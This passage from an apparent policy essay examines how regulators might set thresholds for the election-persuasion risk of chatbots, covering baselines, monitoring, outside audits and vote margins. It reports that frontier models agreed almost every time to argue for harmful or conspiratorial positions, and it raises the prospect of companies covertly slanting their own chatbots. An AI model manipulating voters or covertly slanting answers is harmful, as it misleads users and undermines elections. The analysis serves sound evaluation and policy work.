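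Estimated votes can depend more on the assumptions than on the measurements. Experts' guesses about how much of a video's effect survives outside a survey ranged from 1% to 60%. A developer who preferred a low estimate could easily defend one. A regulator would have to set the assumptions in advance, and those assumptions would probably be wrong for some countries.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* argues for measuring AI's advantage over existing campaign methods. Campaigns already spend large sums to change votes, so a model that only does the same at the same price adds little danger. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be new and Google DeepMind's comparison with a world without generative AI follow similar reasoning. This approach avoids treating ordinary campaigning as a hazard, and researchers can test a chatbot and an advertisement in the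 same experiment.

Comparing the cost per vote with that of existing campaign methods works less well for companies that steer their own chatbots. They don't pay for each conversation, so the cost per vote hardly matters to them, and no existing campaign method puts a message into a private conversation that the user began for another reason. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also miss gradual increases in persuasiveness. If each new model were 2 scale points more persuasive than the last, and the test could reliably detect only a difference of 5, every model might appear no more persuasive than its predecessor. After five generations the total increase would be 10 scale points. Comparing every model with the same non-AI baseline, as Google DeepMind also does, would reveal that increase.

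OpenAI prefers to monitor how people use its models. This makes sense for influence operations, because a network of fake accounts shows up in patterns of use that no test before release could reveal. But a developer can't monitor a model that people run on their own computers. Monitoring may also detect an operation only after the vote, and a company that slants its own chatbot is unlikely to report itself.

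Outside audits cover some of these gaps. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how often models agree to argue for harmful or false positions. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus did so almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics. By the later test, GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse. Akbulut and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat such attempts as a measure of successful persuasion, but an audit of attempts can still find a problem that a company can fix.

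Audits are also far cheaper than trials with people. By the same formula, detecting a 1-point difference in how often two versions of a chatbot recommend a party takes about 39,000 answers from each version. Miyazaki and Hall collected nearly that many in their Japanese study.

### Should margins set the threshold?

Developers sell the same model all over the world and can't train a different one for each election. This is an objection to setting the threshold by how close elections are, even if small effects matter only near a cutoff. A level of persuasion that could change the government in Germany might be irrelevant in Portugal in the same year.

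A single threshold could cover many elections. A regulator could add up a model's chances of changing the result in each country where people use it. If an assistant switched 0.1% of voters in 20 evenly matched national races a year, it would be expected to change about one result every four years. But no national regulator is responsible for the worldwide total, and few would restrict a domestic company to protect an election abroad.

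Nobody knows the margin before the vote, so a threshold can't be based on the final margin, but it can be based on forecasts. Safety rules in other fields also rely on uncertain estimates. For example, Google DeepMind's threat models for weapons include estimates of harm that the company describes as highly uncertain. Forecasters can at least check election estimates against past results and polls.

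A more serious problem is that a rule against any model that could change a result would prohibit every model, along with newspapers and canvassers, because a single vote can decide an election, as it did in the Canadian district of Terrebonne in 2025. Regulators could instead limit how much a model changes a candidate's chance of winning. For example, they might accept a model that adds no more than 1 percentage point in a level race. Under the forecast used earlier, that model could switch up to about 0.075% of voters.

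A limit like that is reasonable in principle but almost impossible to verify. If a fifth of voters use the assistant, the limit corresponds to changing each user's chance of voting for the candidate by less than 0.4 percentage points. An experiment would need about 280,000 people per group to detect an effect that small. A developer would have to rely on a series of assumptions to show compliance, and a regulator would have little evidence to dispute them.

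Counting votes also doesn't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. In several of the experiments described earlier, chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them facts, and a voter who changes sides after learning something true hasn't been harmed. A threshold based only on votes would penalise a model for persuading people honestly. Akbulut and colleagues separate rational persuasion, which gives people evidence they can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses their reasoning. Margins help estimate what is at stake in an election, but they can't show whether the persuasion was legitimate.

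An independent body would need to fix the method and the limit well before an election. A government that could decide which chatbot was too persuasive shortly before a close election would have a conflict of interest, because it has a stake in the result. In Germany, members of the parties that would have lost seats to BSW had a similar conflict when they voted on whether to recommend a recount.

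These objections are reasons not to use margins to decide whether a model is safe to release, but margins can still help auditors decide when and where to look for problems. Election dates, electoral thresholds and the finalists in a runoff are public before the vote. Auditors could test how chatbots describe small parties near a 5% threshold, or repeat their tests between the first round and the runoff. People ask chatbots about elections far more often around Election Day, so a slant that appeared then would reach many more voters than the same slant two months earlier.
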